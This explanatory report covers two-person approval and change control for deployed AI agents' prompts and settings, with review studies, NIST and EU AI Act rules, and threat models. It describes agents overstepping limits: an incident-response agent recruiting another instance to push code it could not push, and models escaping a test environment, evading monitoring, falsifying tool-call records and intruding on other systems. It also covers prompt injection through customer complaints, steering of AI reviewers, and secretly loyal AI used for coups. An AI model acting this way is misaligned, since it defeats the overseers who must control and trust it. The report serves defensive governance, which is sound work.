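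Google's check requires the same review for configuration supplied at deployment as for code, so one engineer can't change a parameter alone. Changes to the policy itself also need review. At least once a day, another process compares the running programs with their current policies and notifies the owners of any that don't comply. Services without sensitive data may have looser policies. Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, such as iterative development of machine-learning code, and that it uses other controls for that work.

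If the shop supplied its prompt and refund limit as deployment settings, a check like Google's would cover both.

### Where AI companies ask for two approvals

AI companies have mostly described two-person approval as a way to protect model weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report on new security measures says that an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. The clearest evidence for prompts is the Claude Code team's rule that a code owner must approve every edit to the system prompt. The two team members who described the rule didn't say whether a code owner can approve their own edit.

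OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased model weights. The list doesn't mention prompts, but OpenAI describes it as incomplete. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI also requires multi-party approval for infrastructure changes. It is unclear whether a system prompt counts as infrastructure.

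xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) names system prompts as one of the safeguards that make its models refuse dangerous requests. Its security measures include encrypted weights, role-based access and monitoring, but no second approver for prompt edits. According to Engadget, xAI had promised after the May 2025 Grok edit that employees would be unable to modify the prompt without review. The promise may still hold, but the framework doesn't repeat it.

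A company has good reasons to guard weights more closely than prompts. It can't recall stolen weights, but it can replace a bad prompt in seconds. Staff probably also edit prompts far more often than they need to handle weights, so requiring a second approval for prompt edits would take more time. But an agent with an edited prompt may pay out a shop's money for hours before anyone replaces the prompt, and the shop can't recall that money either.

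### Stolen accounts and missed faults

A simple calculation shows what the rule does about stolen accounts. Suppose six employees can approve changes to the refund agent, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If these events are independent, the chances that an intruder controls at least one account, or at least two, are:

At least one: 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

At least two: 1 − 0.99⁶ − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.15%

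Suppose each of six approvers' accounts has a 1% chance of being taken over, independently of the others. Requiring two accounts instead of one then makes it about forty times less likely that an intruder can approve a change, reducing the chance to about 0.15%. Both the 1% and the independence are assumptions. An intruder who breaks into the company's login system gets all six accounts at once, and a 0.5% chance of such a break-in would raise the 0.15% to about 0.65%, more than four times as much. Adding approvers for convenience also raises the risk. With twenty approvers instead of six, the chance that an intruder independently gets at least two accounts rises to 1.7%.

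The other calculation concerns harmful changes that a reviewer reads and fails to recognise. Suppose each of two reviewers misses such a change with probability 0.3. If their judgements are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

In practice, two colleagues often make the same mistake, because they trust the same author, see the same test results or read only the changed lines. Suppose that in 30% of cases their judgements coincide completely, so that if one misses the fault, the other does too. In the remaining 70% they judge independently. Then the chance that both miss it is:

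0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.153

These inputs are also assumptions, chosen to show how much a shared blind spot matters. The blind spot raises the failure rate for two reviewers from 9% to about 15%, which is still half the rate for one reviewer. The caching bug in Claude Code passed several human and automated reviews, which shows that reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

Both results also assume two reviewers besides the author. Level 4 counts a trusted author as one of the two people, and an author who makes a harmful edit, by mistake or on purpose, won't stop it. That leaves one reviewer to catch an ordinary employee's harmful edit, so the failure rate is 0.3. To get the lower figures, the shop would have to require two reviewers in addition to the author.

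This also weakens the protection against stolen accounts. A thief who controls only one account can propose a harmful change and hope that an honest colleague approves it. With six approvers and one attempt, the thief's chance of success is the 5.7% chance of holding exactly one account, times the 0.3 chance that a colleague approves the change, plus the 0.15% chance of holding two or more accounts. The total is about 1.9%, so the rule cuts the risk by a factor of about three instead of forty. If the shop's reviewers approved everything, the rule would hardly cut the risk at all.

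These calculations leave out some failures. An early version of SLSA's *Source integrity threats* excludes collusion between two trusted people and harmful changes written to look harmless from its scope. It uses two people's agreement as a proxy for what the company intends. An administrator may also be able to switch the rule off.

### How carefully reviewers read

Software teams usually review changes as pull requests, proposed edits that colleagues can comment on and approve before the edits join the main code. AI agents now write many of these, and there is good evidence that reviewers haven't kept up.

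*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The company kept pace largely by letting work bypass human reviewers.

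A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these counts don't prove that reviewers missed more faults. Changes that undo earlier ones grew more slowly than changes overall (1.4 times per developer, against 1.8). This suggests that quality held up, although a team can undo only the faults it notices. A crash is hard to miss, but staff at the shop might not notice for weeks that the agent had stopped asking for photographs.

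*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar fall in public projects, where human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had dropped by about half since early 2024, based on between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Comments also fell on changes with no detected AI use. The paper interprets the fall as a sign of reduced attention, but AI reviewers may also be making some of the comments that people used to make. AI-written changes received a human review less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that prolific users of AI accounted for much of it.

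Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. People took part in reviewing only 16%. That low rate partly reflects which projects the researchers counted. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments there on AI-written changes were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% for human-written changes. Someone who steers an agent towards a finished change has become partly its author, which makes them less useful as an independent reviewer.

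Other studies also find that projects treat agent-written and human-written code more similarly than the 61% figure suggests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests. They merged most of these without revision, as they did most human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. So when people do engage with AI-written code, they may have to work slightly harder.

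All of these studies concern ordinary code, and they measure attention rather than the share of faults that reviewers catch, so the 0.3 in the calculation could be far too high or too low for prompts. A prompt edit is usually short enough for a busy reviewer to read in full, but reading it doesn't reveal its effects, as Anthropic found with its length limit for Claude Code. Level 4 requires the system to show reviewers clearly what will change, which for a prompt means showing the words. The shop would have to add the results of its test conversations to show reviewers the effects.

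The shop could also keep configuration changes separate from other work. SLSA suggests requiring the designated experts for each part of the source to approve any change to it. Someone from the shop's payments team, not just another engineer, would then have to approve a new limit.

### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

An AI reviewer doesn't tire and can read every change within minutes. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% of 2,590 respondents had used AI to review code. The researchers found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of reviewing so many changes, but they note that a heavy review load may be what leads people to adopt the tools.

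Whether an AI's approval counts towards a two-person rule depends on who wrote the rule. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* documentation, its AI reviewer leaves comments by default, and these don't count as approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). They can restrict this to certain file paths, and any later edit cancels the approval, as it would a human's. With this setting on, GitHub would accept a change written by an employee and approved only by Copilot if the rule requires one approval. SLSA's Level 4 would not, because it defines a trusted person as a human.

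*Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, GitHub's 2025 guidance for the preview of its coding agent, says that the person who assigned a task to Copilot can't give the required approval for the resulting change. Otherwise, one employee could have the agent write a change and then approve it alone.

Anthropic lets AI approve some code changes. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, says that Claude writes about 80% of its merged code and that several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, check every pull request. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and keeps strict human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, AI can approve changes, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer begins in shadow mode, in which it only comments and a human still approves. Staff also test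 these reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them.

The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website and missed the rest. Clinton doesn't say how often the reviewers miss the malicious changes that staff plant, which is the most important figure for tampering.

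Clinton also argues that separate AI reviewers don't share biases and blind spots. This is doubtful if they run on the same model, even with different instructions. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 30% of harmful changes, and the second always matches the first in 80% of cases and judges independently in the rest. Both would miss a harmful change with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.09 ≈ 0.26, compared with 0.3 for one reviewer, so the second adds little. The mistakes of an AI and a human probably overlap less, which is a good reason to use both.

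An AI reviewer is weakest against deliberate tampering. The author of a change writes part of the text that the reviewing model reads, and may be able to influence its verdict that way. Someone using a stolen account could also keep revising a rejected change until the AI approved it, whereas a colleague might question the repeated attempts. An employee who can edit both the refund agent's prompt and the AI reviewer's instructions effectively holds both approvals.

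Agents may also try to enlist other agents. Clinton describes an incident-response agent that could not change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught this. An AI reviewer would have been less reliable if the first agent could message it.

The shop should therefore not count an AI as the second person for changes to its prompt, tool descriptions or permission settings. It could let Copilot approve changes to less important files, and also let it check configuration changes and block them, but not approve them. A false alarm would then waste some time, but a human would still review any faulty change that Copilot missed.

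### Quick fixes and emergencies

The main objection to the rule is that it slows people down. If a prompt makes an agent start offering refunds for kettles the shop never sold, the one employee on duty shouldn't have to wake a colleague before withdrawing the prompt. A small company also shouldn't need two people for every trivial task. Both problems shrink if one person can reduce what the agent may do or return to an approved version, and only expanding its powers takes two.

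| Change to the refund agent | People needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off refunds | One | The agent can pay nothing |
| Lower the limit from 100 to 50 dollars | One | A program can confirm that the new rule is stricter |
| Return to the named fallback prompt | One | Two people have already approved it |
| Raise the limit from 100 to 200 dollars | Two | The agent could pay more |
| Rewrite a sentence in the prompt | Two | Nobody can calculate the effect, even if the wording looks stricter |
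| Remove the order lookup tool | Two, unless refunds are off | The agent might pay on the customer's word alone |

The last row shows that fewer permissions don't always make an agent safer. A single employee could also do harm by switching off refunds out of spite. Customers would be annoyed, but the shop could pay them the next day, whereas it might never recover money the agent wrongly paid out.

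Rollback also needs a limit, or one person could bring back last year's prompt. Each signed release could name one earlier version as its fallback. The loader would let any employee switch to that version but require two new approvals for anything older.

Sometimes one person has a good reason to expand the agent's powers. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a 140-dollar kettle on a Saturday night, and the only employee on duty wants the agent to refund it. An emergency procedure would let that employee raise the limit alone, with others reviewing the decision afterwards. In Google's system, an engineer can likewise override the check at deployment but has to submit a justification. The system logs the details with a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. It also keeps checking regularly for programs started under the override.

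The shop could copy this and add two limits. The emergency setting could allow refunds of no more than 150 dollars and expire after four hours unless a second person renewed it. On Monday, a colleague would check the reason for the change and every refund above 100 dollars that the agent paid in the meantime.

Later review can't stop the first bad payment, and a thief with a stolen login could use the emergency procedure too. The alert therefore has to reach someone else at once, through a channel that the person making the change can't switch off. The shop should also count how often staff use the procedure. If they use it every weekend, the two-person rule isn't working at weekends, and hiring a second person for that shift or raising the normal limit would be better than relying on the emergency procedure.

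## Which laws and standards cover changes to a deployed agent?

Neither the US government's main security standard nor the EU's AI law requires the refund shop to have two people approve each change to its agent. The rules depend heavily on who runs the agent and what it does.

Two edits show the differences. In the first, an employee adds "Use a warm, informal tone" to the agent's prompt. In the second, an employee raises the limit on a single refund from $100 to $10,000.

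### NIST's change controls

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies have to apply it to their systems. A private company can adopt it voluntarily or agree to it in a contract.

Control CM-3 covers the approval of changes. An organisation decides which kinds of change to control, reviews each such change for its effect on security, and keeps a record. NIST also publishes enhancements, which make a control stricter. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* reproduces an older wording of the first enhancement to CM-3, under which software documents each proposed change, notifies its approvers, and blocks the change until they approve it.

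CM-5 limits who can make changes. NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-5*, covers changes to hardware, software, firmware and operational procedures. The refund limit is a software setting, so raising it is clearly covered. The explanation doesn't mention prompts, but a prompt is deployed with software and serves much the same purpose as a written procedure for staff, so the tone edit is probably covered too. An organisation could still leave prompts off its list of controlled changes.

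Enhancement 4 to CM-5 is a two-person rule, which NIST calls dual authorization. In the wording on the website Open Security Architecture, each organisation names the components that the rule covers, so an agency could apply it to its firewall but not to its agent. The site marks enhancement 1, which includes automatic audit records, as part of the control set for high-impact systems. It doesn't mark enhancement 4 this way, so that enhancement appears to be optional even for those systems.

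According to an older NIST explanation on STIG Viewer, another reference site, the two people should be able to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. This check is narrower than the review SLSA requires at its highest level. Two engineers could confirm that the live prompt contains the approved sentence about tone without considering how that sentence affects refunds. Someone would have to consider that effect earlier, in the CM-3 review.

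Inspectors general can check whether a federal agency follows its controls. The Defense Department's inspector general did this for the NSA's two-person rule. An organization that adopts the catalogue voluntarily has to show its records only to the parties, if any, named in its contracts.

NIST is also planning overlays that adapt the catalogue to single agents and to groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) mentions configuration settings among the components the project will address. As of its last update on 20 October 2026, that page listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. The update renamed the project to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

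### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies its main rules on changes only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its use in an area covered by the Act's Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy.

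These duties haven't started yet. An amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed them and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission doesn't treat agents as a separate category, because the Act's definitions of AI systems and models already cover them.

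The shop's refund agent doesn't fall within any of the listed areas, so neither edit triggers a high-risk duty. The high-risk rules protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and don't cover a shop's risk of losing 10,000 dollars at a time. When the Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The shop has a transparency duty because its agent talks to customers. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The higher limit doesn't break the law, but the tone edit could, for example if the agent starts introducing itself as Emma from the returns desk.

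A prompt edit can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from a European research centre on regulation, describes a company that uses a general chat system and a prompt template to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if the underlying technology is the same. The rules are less clear when HR staff informally use a general assistant to compare candidates, or when an agent takes on such a task by itself as part of a larger one. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on both cases.

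### What counts as a substantial modification

To see how the high-risk rules treat edits, suppose a city buys a version of the refund agent to pay emergency aid. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, cites a system whose main function is to grant aid as an example of a high-risk system. The vendor assessed the agent for payments of up to 100 euros, and the city now makes the same two edits, with the amounts in euros.

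Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change to a system already in use is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider didn't foresee or plan the change in its conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements.
- The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

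Raising the limit probably meets both conditions. The vendor planned for small payments, and safeguards that were adequate for 100 euros, such as occasional checks by staff, may not be adequate for 10,000. The purpose may also have changed, because the Act's definition of purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider describes. But if the vendor had assessed and documented limits up to 10,000 euros from the start, the same edit would probably not count. CERRE points out that vendors can therefore choose how broadly to define the first assessment.

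The tone edit probably isn't substantial, but the definition depends on a change's effects, and the wording alone doesn't show those. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code looked equally harmless but lowered coding quality. If the warmer prompt led the agent to approve claims without documents, the edit could affect the accuracy that the Act requires. The city would have to test the new prompt to know whether it does.

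No official guidance on such edits existed in June 2026, when CERRE published its paper. The Commission had released draft guidelines in May on which systems are high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes these guidelines as influential but not strictly binding. The Commission had yet to publish its guidelines on substantial modification. The Act's preamble gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples, but these don't help much in judging a change to a sentence in a prompt.

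CERRE proposes that the guidance list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risk. Its list includes changed safety thresholds and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". These fit the higher limit better than the tone edit. CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper, and companies like these would benefit from that position. CERRE says its work is academically independent.

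A strict reading would be burdensome, however, because agents change so often, while a lenient one would let small edits add up. Seven doublings would take the limit from 100 euros to 12,800, and the city might treat each one as routine. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether small changes have together become substantial, although this would add work.

A change to one system can also alter another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm. A planned update to the first may make the second less reliable, even though nobody has substantially modified either. The city would face a similar problem if its agent read the rules for aid from a web page that another department maintained.

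When a modification is substantial, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including aid, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For regulated products, an outside body often has to approve the result. AESIA reports that this has taken 6 to 12 months on average for medical devices in Spain, and is now reaching 18 months. A prompt edit that takes staff a minute might then need more than a year for approval, which gives a company a strong reason to plan for likely changes in the first assessment, or to decide that an edit isn't substantial.

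### Who is responsible after a change

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, whoever makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties. If the city raised the limit, it would become the provider of the modified agent in place of the vendor. The city would then have to carry out the new assessment, even though it may know much less than the vendor about how the agent works.

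The vendor still has to help, and since July 2026 the text has specified that this help can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor of an ordinary system can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn it into a high-risk one. CERRE found no direct duty on the city to tell the vendor about its edit, so the vendor might never learn that it was no longer responsible.

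Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components about the information and access they will give it. The city could use that agreement to require notice before a supplier rewrites a tool description. But the duty doesn't extend to people who publish free, open-source tools, so the author of a skill that the city copied from GitHub might have no such obligation to the city.

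None of this requires a second approver. The European Commission says that the Act doesn't prescribe any particular internal governance. Providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, but one person could be responsible for approving prompts.

### Logs and protection from tampering

High-risk systems have to be able to record events automatically. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A log of payments alone would hardly do this, since it wouldn't show when someone changed the agent. The city could reasonably conclude that it also has to log each version of the prompt and settings, though the article doesn't mention either. It could meet this stricter reading with little effort by storing the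 digest of the signed configuration with every decision and keeping the file that each digest identifies.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft notes on the EU AI Act. That is short for investigating tampering, given that the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli went unnoticed for more than two years. Under Article 21 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority can request a provider's logs, but the public can't.

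Article 15, also as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An intruder who rewrote the city's prompt through a database flaw would fit this description. An employee who raised the limit with a valid login might not, because the employee is not a third party and did not exploit a flaw.

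A provider can also rely on a cybersecurity certificate. According to AESIA, a system certified under a recognised EU scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. The certificate would give little assurance against prompt tampering if the certifier examined only the software.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify tampering

Security teams also use two guides that aren't law. One is a list of the ten most critical risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists the fourth as "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", or ASI04. *OWASP ASI04*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives examples that include hidden instructions in tool descriptions and in prompt templates from outside sources. ASI04 would therefore cover a supplier who planted an instruction in the email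 tool's description. It would fit less well if an employee edited the shop's own prompt, because nothing came from a supplier.

*Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, covers changes to the system prompt, the settings of connected tools, and the controls that keep a human involved. According to the entry, such changes outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. A separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, covers changes to a tool's description, parameters or hidden logic, including tools connected through MCP.

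ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so whether an edit counts as an attack depends on who made it. An intruder's tone edit would count as a modified configuration even if the wording were harmless, but an authorised manager's decision to raise the limit to 10,000 dollars wouldn't count, even if it were reckless. A security team can use these categories to list threats and compare incidents, but they don't specify who at the shop should approve an edit. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, has not yet linked either technique to the files or records it affects.

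### The two edits compared

| Rule | Change of tone | Limit raised to 10,000 | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, for those who use it | Probably a controlled change | A controlled change | NIST mentions software but not prompts |
| EU AI Act, for the shop | Allowed if customers still know they are dealing with an AI | No duty found | Fairly clear, since refunds aren't in Annex III |
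| EU AI Act, for the city | Probably not substantial, unless decisions change | Probably substantial, unless the vendor planned for it | Depends on interpretation and future guidance |
| Two-person approval | Only if the organisation chooses it | Only if the organisation chooses it | Clear under both NIST and the AI Act |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tampering if an adversary did it | Tampering if an adversary did it | Clear, but creates no duty |

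The largest gap for the shop is in record-keeping. The AI Act does not require the shop to keep the old prompt, record who raised the limit, or let an outsider see the prompt or the record. Nor does NIST's catalogue, unless the shop has adopted it. Consumer or payments law may still apply to the refunds.

The organisation editing an agent, in this case the city, is usually the first to decide whether the edit is substantial, and an employee adjusting a limit may not think to ask. The city could have its release program block any limit above the one the vendor assessed until someone responsible for compliance has considered whether the change is substantial. Prompt edits would still need tests and a person to judge the results.

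## Who controls the people and programs that can change an agent?

Suppose the refund shop requires two of six named employees to approve every change to its agent. The repository that stores the configuration enforces this rule, but any of its administrators could switch the rule off, raise the refund limit and switch the rule back on, using only their existing access.

The shop could require two administrators to agree before anyone suspends the rule, but then it would have to ask who can appoint administrators. The same problem affects everything else the rule relies on. Someone who can add names to the list of approvers can add a friend. A help desk employee who can reset passwords may be able to log in as two approvers and give both approvals. Someone who can use the signing key can sign a file nobody reviewed, and someone who can write to the live database may not need a signature or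 an approval. Turning off the logs helps whoever changed the agent avoid discovery, though it doesn't change the agent itself.

Every control needs another control over the people who can alter it. Adding rules can't end this regress, because every rule runs on a machine that somebody administers. But the shop can count the people and programs that can change the agent without anyone else's approval, and reduce that number.

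### Drawing the routes

The shop should start from the running agent and work backwards, because a job title doesn't show what someone's account can do. It should ask what the agent reads when it starts, which accounts can write to the places it reads from, and who can grant that access or log in as those accounts. Each answer adds an arrow to a diagram, and a complete path from a person or program to the running configuration is called a route.

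Wang and colleagues draw a similar graph to show what an agent can reach. In their notation, (*a*, *g*, *t*) means *a* can reach *t* only by passing a control *g*, such as human approval, while (*a*, ⊥, *t*) means no control stands between them. The notation can also show who or what can change an agent, if *a* can be a person, an account or a program. If no step on a route requires a second person, one actor can take that route alone.

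Their program, AgentFlow, includes every step that an agent's code permits, because nobody can predict which ones the model will take. In 5,399 agent programs, it found 238 risky paths from prompts to tools. The shop should likewise include every possible route in its drawing. An engineer who has never edited the live database still belongs there if her account can write to it, since someone might steal the account. But AgentFlow reads source code, so it wouldn't find a route through a help desk. The shop would have to find that route by checking its access lists or asking the staff who reset passwords.

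### Counting the routes to the refund agent

Suppose a deployment program copies each approved configuration from the repository to the live database, where the agent reads it. The shop hasn't yet installed the loader that checks signatures. It already requires two people to reset an approver's password or change the list of approvers. With invented numbers, the drawing shows three kinds of route that one actor can take alone:

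| Route | Actors | Possible fix | Single-actor routes left after this fix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the two-person rule | 4 repository administrators | Require a second administrator | 10 |
| Write to the live database | 9 accounts | Make the accounts read-only | 5 |
| Release an unapproved version | 1 deployment program | Have a separate program check each release | 13 |

The shop intended any two of its six approvers to authorize a change to the agent, which allows 15 different pairs. If none of the other actors overlap, there are also 4 + 9 + 1 = 14 ways to make a change without a pair.

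Making the nine database accounts read-only removes the most routes, and staff who use them only to look up orders wouldn't notice. Suppose each of the 14 actors has the same 1% yearly chance of takeover that the earlier calculation assumed for approvers. The chance that an intruder controls at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13%

The chance of controlling two of the six approvers was 0.15%. Making the database accounts read-only reduces the 13% to about 5%, and requiring a second administrator as well reduces it to about 1%. A shop that spent months improving its reviews but ignored its database would address very little of the risk.

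The loader would close ten routes because it rejects an unapproved file whether a database user or the deployment program put it there. The four administrators would keep their route if the signing service signs whatever the repository accepts. Anyone who can replace the loader or edit its list of trusted signers would also have a new route. If three engineers can do that, the shop would have seven single-actor routes instead of 14. It could then apply the two-person rule to changes to the loader and to the rule itself, but it could lock itself out if too many approvers left at once. A sealed recovery credential, split between two people, would let it back in.

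In a real access list, the number of routes may differ from the number of actors. If three of the database accounts belong to repository administrators, the 14 routes belong to only 11 actors, and those three people can still change the agent after losing their database access. A shared account counts once, but several people may know its password. The 14 routes also leave out the model vendor, the owners of outside tools and the web editor, none of whom needs access to the repository or the database.

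### Agents that can edit agents

The deployment program follows fixed steps. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that reads customers' complaints and improves the refund agent's prompt. This would add only one actor to the drawing, but it would open the fifteenth route to every customer, because a prompt injection in a complaint could make the new agent delete the photograph rule.

An agent that can edit its own instructions has the same weakness. If it can also edit its permissions, it can raise the 100-dollar limit itself. When agents divide up work, one often writes the instructions for the next, so the receiving agent's permissions should come from outside both of them. Otherwise, an agent without payment access could get a refund paid by instructing one that has it.

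AI companies have already had trouble containing their internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. They found falsified records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early terminations. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make internal agents' activity much less likely to be monitored. These findings are a good reason to keep monitoring settings and logs where agents can't write to them, although they don't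 concern agents rewriting their own prompts.

An agent is somewhat less autonomous when it can't approve changes to its own prompts and permissions. A coding agent that needs one more permission at night has to wait until morning. The refund agent may detect that customers keep sending photographs of the wrong kettle, but it can only propose a new instruction. If it proposed 20 edits a day and each took two reviewers five minutes, the reviews would take 200 minutes of staff time, and the reviewers would probably soon stop reading carefully.

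The shop can restore some of that autonomy. The agent could combine its proposals into one weekly edit, with test results attached, or switch between prompts that two people have already approved. It could also stop its own refunds at any time. For an unusual task, an ask rule like Claude Code's would let a person approve a single action, so the agent wouldn't need new standing permissions. These arrangements suit a refund agent better than one whose job is to build and improve other agents. An AI company that automates its research would lose much more time waiting for people, and its competitors might not wait.

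### When the people in charge are the risk

The controls described so far depend on the organisation's leaders wanting them to work. The shop's owner could order two employees to approve a change, or replace them with two who would. This is often legitimate, since the owner is entitled to decide what the shop refunds. This power is more dangerous when agents do the work of an army or a government.

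Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and that a leader who loses the support of enough of them loses power. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

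An AI system may be openly loyal to an institution's leaders without anyone having planned a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains AI systems to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers refuse because the limits would reduce productivity. In another scenario, a military trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots sometimes follow it.

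A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. In its scenario, the executive first replaces staff with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and an army eventually buys one of them. A two-person approval rule would fail early in this sequence, when an AI system that obeys the executive takes over the second approver's job.

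All of this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Forethought judged that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very hard then, because it needed so much technical labour. It expected that obstacle to shrink as AI took over AI research. By September 2026, Charnock and colleagues were reporting that developers increasingly used their most capable models to automate parts of that research.

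Forethought recommends that developers write rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Developers should also have independent groups test whether models follow those rules, and should audit the models, their training data and training code. Security should hold even against senior executives. In the shop's drawing, this would mean that no unguarded route starts from the owner. Several independent parties should have access to the strongest AI capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

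A powerful leader could remove these safeguards first. Forethought accepts that this risk is real but argues that one company's leader can't remove government oversight alone, and that leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises. This argument is stronger for a chief executive than for a head of state who appoints the overseers.

Refusal rules also require an AI system to judge whether an order is legal. Courts and ministers may disagree about that in a constitutional crisis, and a system that wrongly refused a lawful order could do serious harm too. Forethought concedes it may be hard to prevent coups reliably without making AI less useful for other work. Whoever writes the refusal rules also gains some of the power the rules are meant to limit.

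Sharing capabilities creates a different risk. The strongest systems may help with hacking or weapons design, and each additional party with access could leak them. Forethought's proposal is more limited than public release, but it still conflicts with the usual security advice to give access to as few people as possible.

### Why configuration checks can't find a trained loyalty

Suppose a chief executive adds a line to an agent's system prompt telling it to put her orders above company policy. The line changes the file's digest and appears in the change log, and any reviewer with access can read it. If she instead has that loyalty trained into the model's weights before the company adopts that version, it doesn't appear in the prompt or permissions. The signed file identifies the model only by its name and version, and pinning that version keeps the loyalty in place.

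Behavioural tests might find the loyalty, but only if they create a situation in which the model acts on it. Other methods examine the training data, the training code or the model's internal workings. The shop can't examine any of these for a vendor's model, so it would have to rely on the vendor or on someone who had inspected the vendor's work.

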